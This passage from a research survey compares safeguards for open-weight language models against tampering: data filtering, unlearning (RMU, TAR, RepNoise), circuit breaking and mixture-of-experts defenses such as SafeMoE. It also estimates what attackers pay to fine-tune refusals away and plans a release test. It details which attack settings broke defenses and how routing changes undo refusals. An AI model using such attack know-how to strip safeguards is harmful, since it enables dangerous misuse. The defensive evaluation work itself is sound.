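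For the main attack, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the 24,453 documents for two passes, about 305 million tokens in total, using full fine-tuning in two runs and LoRA in two others. This took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics cards. They compared filtering with circuit breaking (called representation rerouting in section 2) and with a version of circuit breaking that added latent adversarial training. They left out TAR because of its cost and because it damages general ability.

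Which safeguard worked better depended on the attack. Before tampering, circuit breaking worked better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions. Under fine-tuning, filtering worked better, and it withstood more than ten times as much training as the safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores, as one would expect if the knowledge was missing rather than hidden.

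O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about what this means for a real attacker. The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in training, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more. The researchers expect good data to be a greater obstacle than compute, since creating WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000. They also note that a stronger attack might recover more knowledge.

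Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that an attacker puts in the prompt. When the team supplied a paper's abstract with each question, filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text combined. Filtering also seems to work for facts rather than attitudes. The team tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful content filtered out, and they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

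These results cover one size and one architecture. The models were also weaker than other open models of that size, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered version got about half of WMDP's biology questions right and spent the rest of its compute on filtering experiments. O'Brien and colleagues leave the effect of scale to future work. Testing it takes a lot of compute because each filter requires training a new model from scratch, whereas a developer can add RMU to a finished model.

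### Filtering from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained filtered models at several sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small contain too little knowledge of dangerous subjects to test, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. A classifier marked the medical words in the training text. In one version, called loss masking, the model still received those words as input but was not trained to predict them. In another, called token removal, a placeholder replaced them. For comparison, they also trained models on data with whole medical documents deleted.

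They measured the effect by asking how much less training would leave an ordinary model equally bad at medicine. Let $L(C)$ be the prediction error on medical text of an unfiltered model trained with compute $C$. If a filtered model trained with compute $C$ has error $\ell$, they find the compute $C'$ at which $L(C') = \ell$ and report the slowdown

$$\frac{C}{C'}.$$

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document deletion and over 7,000-fold for token removal. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing.

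The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. They chose the learning rate that got each model there fastest. At 1.8 billion parameters, the number of tokens needed, relative to an unfiltered model that had gone through RMU, was:

| Safeguard | Tokens needed to relearn, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Deleting documents | 1.5 |
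| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

Relative to the compute used to train them, larger models needed less relearning data, with both filtering and RMU. So Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering becomes more effective with scale applies to what a released model knows before an attack, not to how well it resists relearning by this measure.

Restoring removed knowledge can take more compute in a larger model even if it takes a smaller share of the model's training compute. For example, suppose restoring a small model takes 1% of its training compute, and restoring a model trained with 100 times as much compute takes 0.1%. The share is ten times smaller, but the attacker needs ten times as much compute.

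RMU weakened faster than filtering as the models grew, so filtering's lead over unlearning widened. If larger models relearned faster only because they learn everything faster, one would expect the two safeguards to weaken at about the same rate. The widening gap suggests that larger models also keep more of what RMU is meant to remove, which agrees with the biography experiments. This evidence is only indirect, because RMU's settings may also suit some model sizes better than others.

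The table probably understates the filtered models' lead over the RMU model because it requires a full match with the unfiltered model. The RMU model's error fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually, so the gap in fine-tuning needed would be larger for an attacker who would settle for partial recovery.

### Does filtering beat unlearning at more than one size?

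The results hold, but only among fairly small models and against a few unlearning methods. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues compared it with circuit breaking at 6.9 billion. Filtering did better in both studies.

The size of the lead is less consistent. Deleting documents gave only 1.5 times as much resistance as RMU at 1.8 billion parameters, but more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards at 6.9 billion. Model size may not be the reason, because the studies also differ in subject, in the rival safeguard, in what counts as recovery and in how they filtered. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately deleted too much, while Rathi and Radford balanced missed medical text against harmless text deleted by mistake.

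Neither comparison includes MCU. In the biology tests at 8 billion parameters, the model treated with MCU recovered only 3.6 points after relearning. That figure can't be compared with the filtering results, because the relearning attack measured how much hidden knowledge came back, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on text about the subject itself. Fine-tuning a filtered and an MCU-treated version of the same model on the same documents would show which resists longer.

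Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering could shrink again in much larger models. No filter catches everything, and a capable model may learn a dangerous skill from the few texts that get through. If a filter misses 1% of the relevant documents, training on ten times as much text with the same mix of subjects lets through ten times as many of them.

When they randomly flipped some of the filtering classifier's labels, even a small increase in a low error rate made filtering noticeably less effective. In larger models, deleting more text compensated for a poor classifier, but it also reduced general ability. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

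A larger model may also be better at using hazardous text in its prompt, and filtering alone did not protect against this at 6.9 billion parameters.

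## Does an attack budget measured on a small model mean the same on a large one?

The studies of removed and filtered knowledge measured an attacker's effort in texts, training steps or tokens. Other studies use dollars or GPU hours (hours on one graphics card). Model size affects each unit differently. A thousand training steps take nearly nine times as much computation on a model with 70 billion parameters as on one with 8 billion, but the larger model may need fewer steps.

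### What "1,000 steps" leaves out

The number of tokens that a fine-tuning run processes is

$$T = \text{steps} \times \text{examples per step} \times \text{tokens per example}.$$

A developer who says only that a model resists 1,000 steps leaves out the number of examples per step and the number of tokens per example. With 8 examples of 100 tokens in each step, 1,000 steps use 800,000 tokens. With 64 examples of 2,048 tokens, they use 131 million, about 164 times as many.

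*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lists two attacks from the original tests of TAR that both ran for 1,000 steps and differed only in batch size. TAR's inventors reported that the attack with 32 examples per step failed completely, while the one with 64 raised the model's score on WMDP's biology questions from about 25% to about 45%. Chance may explain part of the difference, because repeated runs of these attacks gave widely varying results.

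The learning rate matters as much as the batch. Most of these studies use the AdamW optimizer, which moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate in one step. A thousand steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ can therefore move a weight about as far as a single step at 10⁻³, and Hossain and colleagues search learning rates across that whole range.

Even the batch size can be ambiguous. Hossain and colleagues use 16 examples per graphics card, so four cards that each hold a copy of the model and train on different examples cover 64 per step. A model too large for one card has to be split across several, which then process the same 16 examples together.

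Training steps can't measure attacks that involve no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that robustness to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. A model that withstands 10,000 steps of fine-tuning could still be vulnerable to these attacks.

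### From steps to computing power

A common approximation for the compute of a training run, in arithmetic operations, is

$$C \approx 6NT,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of tokens processed. Reading a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working backward through the model to find how each weight should change takes about four more. In a mixture of experts, $N$ counts only the active parameters.

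The factor of 6 changes with the method. LoRA skips computing gradients for the frozen weights, which lowers the factor to about 4. Gradient checkpointing, a memory-saving technique that Hossain and colleagues use, repeats the forward pass and adds about 2. These adjustments apply equally to small and large models, so the ratio of compute between them stays the same.

The longest run that TamperBench allows has 1,024 steps of 16 examples, each cut off at 2,048 tokens, which gives at most

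$$T = 1{,}024 \times 16 \times 2{,}048 \approx 33.6 \text{ million tokens}.$$

For models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the formula gives

$$C_{8B} \approx 6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (3.36 \times 10^7) \approx 1.6 \times 10^{18},$$

$$C_{70B} \approx 6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (3.36 \times 10^7) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19}.$$

To convert operations into hours, the table assumes that each GPU performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second. This speed is calculated from the 305-million-token attack on filtered models, which took 17 hours on two GPUs. The table also assumes a rental price of $2.50 per GPU hour.

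| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPU hours for one run | 4.5 | 39 |
| Rent for one run | $11 | $98 |
| Rent for 40 runs of this length | $450 | $3,900 |

These figures are upper bounds because most answers to harmful questions are much shorter than 2,048 tokens and a sweep includes shorter runs. If answers averaged 256 tokens, every figure would be an eighth as large. If the search program tried each of its six run lengths equally often, the average run would have 333 steps and a sweep would take about a third of the compute shown. Hossain and colleagues also list a single pass over their 1,350 examples as a setting, which would take only 85 steps. In their training software, however, a step limit normally overrides the number of passes, so the longest runs probably repeat the examples about 12 times.

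### Memory

The compute needed for an attack grows smoothly with model size, but a lack of memory can rule the attack out entirely. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter Llama takes more than 780 gigabytes of graphics memory. That is 12 bytes per parameter, with two for the weight, two for its gradient and eight for the optimizer's two running averages. At the same rate, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 96 gigabytes and a 70-billion-parameter model needs 840, or at least eleven 80-gigabyte cards.

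LoRA avoids most of this because the optimizer tracks only the small added matrices. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) put the memory needed for a 70-billion-parameter model at 70 to 80 gigabytes with the weights rounded to 8 bits, and at least 35 with 4 bits. The larger model then fits on one GPU. Volkov says LoRA cuts the number of trained parameters, and with it the training cost, by three to four orders of magnitude. The number of trained parameters does fall that much, but the amount of computation doesn't, because every token still passes through all the frozen weights.

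Memory limits could therefore change which attack is most practical. An attacker with one or two GPUs can use either full fine-tuning or LoRA at 8 billion parameters, but at 70 billion only LoRA is possible without renting a cluster. A safety claim that covers only LoRA would leave out attackers who can afford the cluster. However, a ranking that treats full fine-tuning as the worst case may overstate what most people could do to a large model.

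### How many fewer examples would cancel the extra cost?

If the larger model needs the same number of tokens, the attack takes 70/8 = 8.75 times as much compute. To use the same compute on both models, an attack that takes 1,350 examples on the small one would have to succeed with about 154 on the large one.

Suppose the number of tokens needed falls with size as $N^{-\gamma}$. Compute then grows as

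$$C \propto N \times N^{-\gamma} = N^{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 1$, doubling the model's size halves the tokens needed, so the total compute stays the same. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the 70-billion-parameter model would need about a third as many tokens but three times as much compute. Bowen and colleagues' evidence from 24 models that larger models need less harmful data doesn't give a value for $\gamma$, because they measured how much models learned from a fixed set of examples, not how many examples each needed to reach the same score.

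Compute is only part of an attack's cost, though. If each of the 1,350 examples costs $1 to write or buy, one full-length run costs $1,361 in total at 8 billion parameters and $1,448 at 70 billion, a difference of only 6%. The larger model would be as cheap to attack if it needed 6% fewer examples. The gap grows with repeated runs, because an attacker pays for the data once but for the compute every time. After 40 full-length runs, the totals are about $1,800 and $5,300.

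A large model's extra compute is therefore hardest to offset with a smaller dataset when the attack already needs little data, as it usually does for removing refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues used 51 harmful examples for models of every size. Even at 2,048 tokens per example, one pass over all 51 with the 405-billion-parameter Llama would take about a sixth of the compute of the longest TamperBench run on an 8-billion-parameter model. With so few examples, even a fiftyfold increase in compute per token doesn't protect the model. Restoring removed or filtered knowledge takes far more text, so an attacker has more to gain if the larger model needs less of it.

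### What attackers have paid

Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. This covered generating the harmful training data and renting one graphics card. Given 783 harmful requests, the original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 and the altered one refused 5. The model's accuracy on MMLU went from 62% to 63%, so the attack did not damage its general ability.

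That figure is a single limit for all the models, so it doesn't show how the budget an attack needs changes with size. For Llama 3 on one card, Volkov reports 5 minutes and under $0.50 at 8 billion parameters, and 45 minutes and under $2.50 at 70 billion. The larger model took nine times as long, close to the 8.75 that the formula predicts for equal amounts of data. With newer fine-tuning methods, though, Volkov reports one minute and 30 minutes, and the formula can't explain that ratio of 30 unless the runs differed in more than size.

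The drop from $200 to $2.50 in less than a year also overstates how much cheaper attacks became. Volkov's price covers only the graphics card, one of his two datasets had been made by Lermen and colleagues for the earlier attack, and the models were different. Still, Volkov estimates that removing safety training took hundreds of GPU hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, so a budget measured in hours or dollars can go out of date even if the model stays the same.

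More recent prices are harder to find. At $2.50 per GPU hour, the 2025 attack on filtered models cost about $85 in compute, and the same number of tokens would cost about $860 at 70 billion parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* estimates, without measuring, that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The formula gives a similar price at 8 billion parameters, where five thousand steps at TamperBench's maximum batch size and sequence length would cost about $55, though they would take 22 GPU hours. At 70 billion, they would cost about $480.

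### Attempts

All these budgets assume that the attacker knows which settings work. Qi and colleagues show how much an attack's result can depend on details that a step count leaves out. They retested two defenses from section 2, TAR and RepNoise, using the models their inventors had released. RepNoise's inventors had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

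RepNoise's original code presented the training examples in the same order every time, so each attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates they tested, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. They found the same with TAR. For each of the three attacks they repeated, the best of five runs raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The original results were within the range of the new ones, so they were not errors, but each was only one outcome of an attack whose results vary widely.

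Other small changes to the tests altered the results too.

| Change to the test | Defense | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Widely used training software instead of the inventors' own | Both | Attacks succeeded more often; RepNoise did no better than no defense |
| Learning rate rises more slowly at the start and falls later | TAR | The attack succeeded consistently |
| Same schedule, but training on biology text that TAR was not meant to remove | TAR | Most of the removed knowledge returned |
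| Test questions put in the model's chat format | TAR, first release | Over 45% correct, instead of about 25%, without any attack |

Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found that a LoRA attack largely broke TAR, though they did not emphasize this in their claims. They released a corrected model that passed the chat-format check, but Qi and colleagues found that it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense.

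The learning-rate result helps explain how TAR works. Under the original settings, the first few steps changed the weights so much that they probably damaged the model. Starting with smaller updates avoided this. Against these attacks, TAR seems to have made some settings fail rather than made successful attacks take longer. Its strength would therefore show up more in the number of attempts an attacker needs than in the number of steps.

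If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose 5% of the settings in a search break a defense at either model size. A budget of $450 pays for 40 full-length runs at 8 billion parameters but only four at 70 billion. The search would find a successful attack 87% of the time on the small model but 19% on the large one. A tester who spends the same amount on both would probably conclude that the defense works better on the larger model, even though it is equally weak on both.

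An attacker could avoid much of this cost by searching for attack settings on a small model and reusing the best ones on the large model. Bowen and colleagues used a single recipe to teach harmful behavior to undefended models of up to 72 billion parameters, but that provides little evidence about defended ones. TAR's weakness depended on the first few steps of the attacker's training, and a large model defended with TAR might require different first steps.

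### Claimed steps and tested steps

*Open Technical Problems* reports that inventors of defenses often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while tests by other teams support only several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues restate both figures as steps, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Ten thousand examples take 625 steps with 16 examples per step and 156 with 64. So RepNoise's claimed resistance to 10,000 examples might mean resistance to a few hundred steps.

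TAR's case is clearer because the claimed resistance and the attacks that broke it are both measured in steps. Qi and colleagues quote an earlier version of the TAR paper as claiming resistance to 5,000 steps against 28 test attacks, yet attacks of 1,000 steps broke the released model. The revised paper by Tamirisa and colleagues claims resistance to hundreds of steps, with up to 26 attacks. All of these tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they don't show that a larger model would resist hundreds of steps. A larger model might fail sooner if it learns more from each step.

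Qi and colleagues compare a durability claim to the rating of a burglar-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating means the safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for TAR or RepNoise would specify the model's size, the kinds of attack, the range of learning rates, the number of steps, the number and length of examples per step, and the number of attempts.

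## What is known about the largest open-weight models?

The budgets in the previous section come mostly from dense models, which use all their parameters to process each token. The largest open-weight models of late 2026 are mixtures of experts, which leave most of their parameters unused for any one token, and several also write out long reasoning before they answer. Either difference could change how well a safeguard survives tampering, but few experiments have tested this.

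### Total and active parameters

Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) reports that 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters are active per token and that it was built for long, multi-step reasoning. A month earlier, the French company Mistral AI released Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Mistral AI's documentation, *Mistral Large 4*, describes the model as a hybrid that combines ordinary instruction-following with reasoning. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is larger, and its weights came out in July. Forkast reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters and a download size of about 1.56 terabytes. That is only about 4.5 bits per parameter, so Moonshot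 must have published most of the weights in compressed form.

Mistral has also published active parameter counts for two other models. Mistral Small 4 uses 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters per token. Mistral Large 3 uses 41 billion of its 675 billion, according to *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), and was released alongside a dense model with 8 billion parameters. The table includes a dense model of that size for comparison. The memory column uses the previous section's figure of 12 bytes per parameter for full fine-tuning.

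| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Compute per token, relative to dense 8B | Memory for full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 1 | 0.1 TB |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 0.75 | 1.4 TB |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 5.1 | 8.1 TB |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 6.9 | 13.2 TB |

Training compute scales with the number of active parameters, while memory scales with the total. Training Mistral Small 4 on a token therefore takes less compute than training the dense model, although Mistral Small 4 has 15 times as many parameters. By the previous section's formula, the longest TamperBench run would cost about $77 in compute on Ergo, compared with $98 on the dense 70B model.

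Memory is the main obstacle. Full fine-tuning of Ergo would need about 165 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each. With LoRA and weights rounded to 4 bits, Mistral Small 4 would fit on one such card, but Ergo would need at least seven just to hold its weights. The $77 estimate is probably too low because an attacker pays for all the cards even when the experts stored on them are idle.

### How experts could change tampering

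Each layer of a dense model passes a token through an attention step, which gathers information from other tokens, and then through a feed-forward network. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many separate ones, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the $k$ experts with the highest scores run, and the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{TopK}(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

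where $E_i$ is expert $i$ and $g_i$ the weight that the router gives it. Many recent designs add shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router does. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, list DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2, Llama 4 and one of the Gemma 4 models among those that have them.

In Mistral Small 4, each token runs through only 4 of the 128 experts in a layer, so a training token leaves the other 124 unchanged. This probably gives little protection against tampering, because each batch contains many tokens. If the router spread them evenly, a batch of 16 examples with 256 tokens each would send 128 tokens to every expert at every step. The usual optimizer also moves a weight by about the same distance whether its gradient is large or small, so an expert that receives few tokens gets noisier updates rather than much smaller ones.

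However, models don't route text evenly across their experts. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) picked the eight experts in each layer that biology text used most relative to general text, and added copies of them to three models. Before any further training, the copies made up only 3–6% of the experts but received 17–27% of the routing weight on biology text. An attacker who trains on one subject may therefore mainly change the experts used most for that subject.

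Refusals may also be concentrated in certain experts. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies, by Lai and colleagues and by Fayyaz and colleagues, in which harmful requests consistently activated the same experts. Disabling those experts made the models much more harmful without any change to the weights. If refusal depends on which experts the router chooses, an attack only needs to change that choice.

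Kim and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning does this. For a harmful request $x$, they compared the probabilities that the router assigns to the experts before and after fine-tuning:

$$d(x) = D_{KL}\big(\text{routing}_{\text{before}}(x)\,\|\,\text{routing}_{\text{after}}(x)\big).$$

The value is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two distributions move apart. In three models, this drift rose during training and correlated strongly with harmfulness, even when the training data was harmless. The correlation could arise because both increase with the number of training steps. But when Kim and colleagues penalized the drift during fine-tuning, harmfulness in the 7-billion-parameter OLMoE fell from 62% to 5%, which suggests that the routing is part of the cause. The effect was just as strong when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

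### Comparing defenses on mixtures of experts

Their method, SafeMoE, alternates ordinary fine-tuning with steps that return the routing of harmful requests to its original state. They compared it with four other defenses after fine-tuning on 5,000 dialogue summaries and 500 harmful examples. SafeInstr adds safe examples to the training data, and SaLoRA starts LoRA's small matrices from values chosen to preserve safety. After fine-tuning, Antidote removes harmful parameters, and SafeDelta keeps only some of the weight changes. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

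| Defense | OLMoE, 7B total | Qwen1.5-MoE, 14B total | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 16B total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 49 | 70 |
| SafeInstr | 46 | 11 | 25 |
| SaLoRA | 24 | 28 | 66 |
| Antidote | 40 | 18 | 70 |
| SafeDelta | 13 | 22 | 47 |
| SafeMoE | 5 | 0 | 1 |

SafeMoE ranks first on all three models, but the order of the other four defenses changes. SafeInstr is last on OLMoE and second on Qwen and DeepSeek. Kendall's $\tau$ for the five defenses is 0 between OLMoE and Qwen, 0.4 between OLMoE and DeepSeek, and 0.6 between Qwen and DeepSeek. Two unrelated orderings of five items would have a $\tau$ of at least 0.6 about 12% of the time. On a second task, writing database queries, the order was the same on Qwen and DeepSeek and again different on OLMoE, so the disagreement may come mostly from OLMoE.

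Kim and colleagues think the older defenses did poorly because most assume every parameter is always active. Their comparison includes no dense model, so this remains a guess. A fair test would apply the same attacks to a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model with similar ability and safety training. No such test seems to have been published.

All five defenses also work during or after fine-tuning, so publishers of open weights can't rely on them (section 2).

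Kim and colleagues then tested five larger models with 500 purely harmful examples. SafeMoE was the only defense they tested, and they compared it with no defense. Two of the models have more than 100 billion parameters. Without the defense, unsafe answers rose from 7% to 79% in Llama 4 Scout (109 billion parameters, 17 billion active) and from 7% to 78% in Mixtral 8x22B (141 billion, 39 billion active). The three smaller models ended with between 67% and 84% unsafe answers, so size made no obvious difference. The attack also lowered Mixtral's accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 78.9% to 66.5%, a drop that would have excluded the run under TamperBench's utility limit. SafeMoE kept unsafe answers at 3% in Llama 4 Scout and 8% in Mixtral.

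Meng and colleagues propose a defense that a developer could apply before release. They train small LoRA matrices attached only to the shared experts, reasoning that an attacker can't route around a component that always runs. On four models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, this lowered the success rate of attacks by up to 60% and reduced average ability by at most 1.4%. The attacks included harmful fine-tuning and removing neurons that matter for safety. But shared experts also learn from every token that an attacker trains on, which is the defense's weak point. And if a developer shipped the added matrices as a separate file, an attacker could leave them out.

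Jin and colleagues compared REX, their method for removing knowledge, with nine other unlearning methods on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Intern-S2. REX copies experts in the model, trains the copies only on hazardous text and the originals only on general text, and trains the router to keep the two apart. The developer then deletes the copies and runs a light version of RMU to remove the remaining hazardous knowledge.

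The best of the nine rival methods depended on the model and the subject. Among those that left the model usable, RMU gave the lowest WMDP score in three of the six combinations of model and subject, and a method called PDU did in two. Gradient difference, which trains the model to do badly on hazardous text and well on other text, was best in the remaining one. RMU led on both biology and cybersecurity for Qwen3.5, but a developer who chose it on that basis would have had the best rival method in only one of the other four combinations.

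Jin and colleagues next fine-tuned every version on up to 250 million tokens of harmless instruction data. On Qwen3.5, RMU's biology score went from 44.1% back up to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%, while REX's rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. But they got the 42.8% by fine-tuning the full model with the extra experts attached and then deleting the experts, which only the developer can do. When they fine-tuned the version with the experts already deleted, which is all an outsider would have, the score rose to 63.0%. So against an outsider, REX's lead over RMU is 15 points rather than 35 on Qwen3.5, and only 5 on Gemma 4. None of these runs used hazardous text, which a deliberate attacker would use.

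### Long reasoning before an answer

A reasoning model writes many intermediate steps before its final answer. Developers can train it to use those steps to consider whether a request is acceptable, so an attack has to change the reasoning or get the model to ignore it. Fine-tuning on short answers might also damage the reasoning, leaving the attacker with a model that complies but is worse at difficult tasks. If the reasoning stays intact, the attacker gets more help than the model's knowledge alone would suggest.

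There is little evidence. Two of the larger models in Kim and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B, can reason before answering. After the attack without SafeMoE, they gave unsafe answers to 84% and 67% of harmful requests, compared with 78–83% for the other three. The attack lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 7.9 points and Qwen3's by only half a point. Reasoning didn't prevent the loss of refusals, but these models differ in too many other ways to show whether it slowed or sped up the loss. Attacking the same model with reasoning on and then off would test this more cleanly.

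Adjustable reasoning makes testing harder because a safeguard that survives tampering at one setting might not at another. Mistral Large 4 has low, medium and high settings, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Longer answers also slow testing. A model that writes 5,000 tokens per request instead of 300 needs about 17 times as much computing time to evaluate, and a hyperparameter sweep repeats the evaluation dozens of times.

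### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out the most thorough public attack on a large mixture-of-experts model. Before releasing its own model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch.

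They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training rewards the good ones. They first rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without reducing scores on a test of graduate-level science. For biology, they then trained the model on expert questions while it used a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking-competition puzzles.

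The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3, in a version without refusals for the biology tests, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It did better than human experts on one written test but much worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

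Cybersecurity training achieved little. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help, and any gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the fine-tuned model did not reach its "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

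OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, but not in the pretraining of o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. With refusals trained out of both models, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini in biology. This result bears on data filtering, but halving the text is much milder than the filters in section 5, which tried to delete all of it, and the two models probably differ in other ways.

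Wallace and colleagues measured how dangerous gpt-oss became after tampering, which is what a release decision needs, but they did not rank defenses. They attacked no other open-weight model and had no version of gpt-oss without the filtering and safety training, so their results don't show whether those safeguards made the attack harder. They did not fine-tune the rival open models, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do. The comparison may therefore make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it is. Their result for gpt-oss could also be too low, since their training data was limited and they didn't try adding back the filtered text.

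### Tests of trillion-parameter models

Open models had become more capable by July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot released its weights. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5 and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity a month earlier, reached step 11. The simulated network had no active defenders.

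The institutes report no tests of modified weights. An attacker may not need to modify the weights for this kind of misuse, because Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. A tamper-resistance score would mean little here, since the unmodified model has hardly any safeguards to remove.

Mistral reports a much stronger starting point for Large 4, with an average refusal rate of 96.6% on three sets of harmful requests before any tampering.

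No published study appears to compare several defenses on an open-weight model with more than 100 billion parameters. The closest test compares SafeMoE with no defense on Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x22B. The 405-billion-parameter Llama in section 4 had no added defense.

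## How should a large open-weight release be tested?

A developer about to release a large open-weight model can't look up a ranking of defenses at that size. It therefore has to compare many defenses on small models, where each attack costs a few dollars, and also attack the model it plans to publish (the release candidate). The procedure below does both for a release candidate with 70 billion parameters.

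| Stage | Checkpoints attacked | Attacks | Training runs | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen at 8 billion parameters | Seven defenses and the undefended baseline | 8 | 2,560 | $9,300 |
| Same family, 2 billion | Three best defenses and the baseline | 4 | 640 | $600 |
| Same family, 32 billion | The same four | 4 | 640 | $9,300 |
| Second family, 8 billion | The same four | 4 | 640 | $2,300 |
| Release candidate, 70 billion | The candidate | 8 | 320 | $10,200 |
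| Total | | | 4,800 | $31,700 |

A checkpoint is one saved version of a model. The eight attacks are those Hossain and colleagues swept with 40 trials each, which makes 320 training runs per checkpoint. The rent estimate uses the assumptions in section 6 and an average run of 333 steps. It excludes the cost of training the defended models and testing them after each attack.

### Screening defenses on a small model

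Each defense's settings should be tuned to the model before screening. Repeating Hossain and colleagues' 30-trial search for all seven defenses would mean training 210 defended models, which is a good reason to run the search at 8 billion parameters.

Testers should measure general ability next, before running any attack. On the Llama models, this would have ruled out CTRL and T-Vaccine and avoided 640 of the 2,560 attack runs.

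The next step tests the remaining defenses against the eight full-strength attacks and one weak attack of at most 64 steps. The strong attacks alone would barely distinguish the defenses, but the weak attack separates those that slow down careless fine-tuning from those that do nothing. It adds little compute, because 40 runs of 64 steps take about as much as eight average runs.

Every attack needs a new search for settings on every checkpoint. If a tester reuses the settings that broke the undefended model, a defense can look robust just by making those settings fail, as TAR did until Qi and colleagues changed the learning-rate schedule. Each checkpoint should also get the same number of trials, rather than the same amount of money (section 6).

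### Is failure on a small model better evidence than success?

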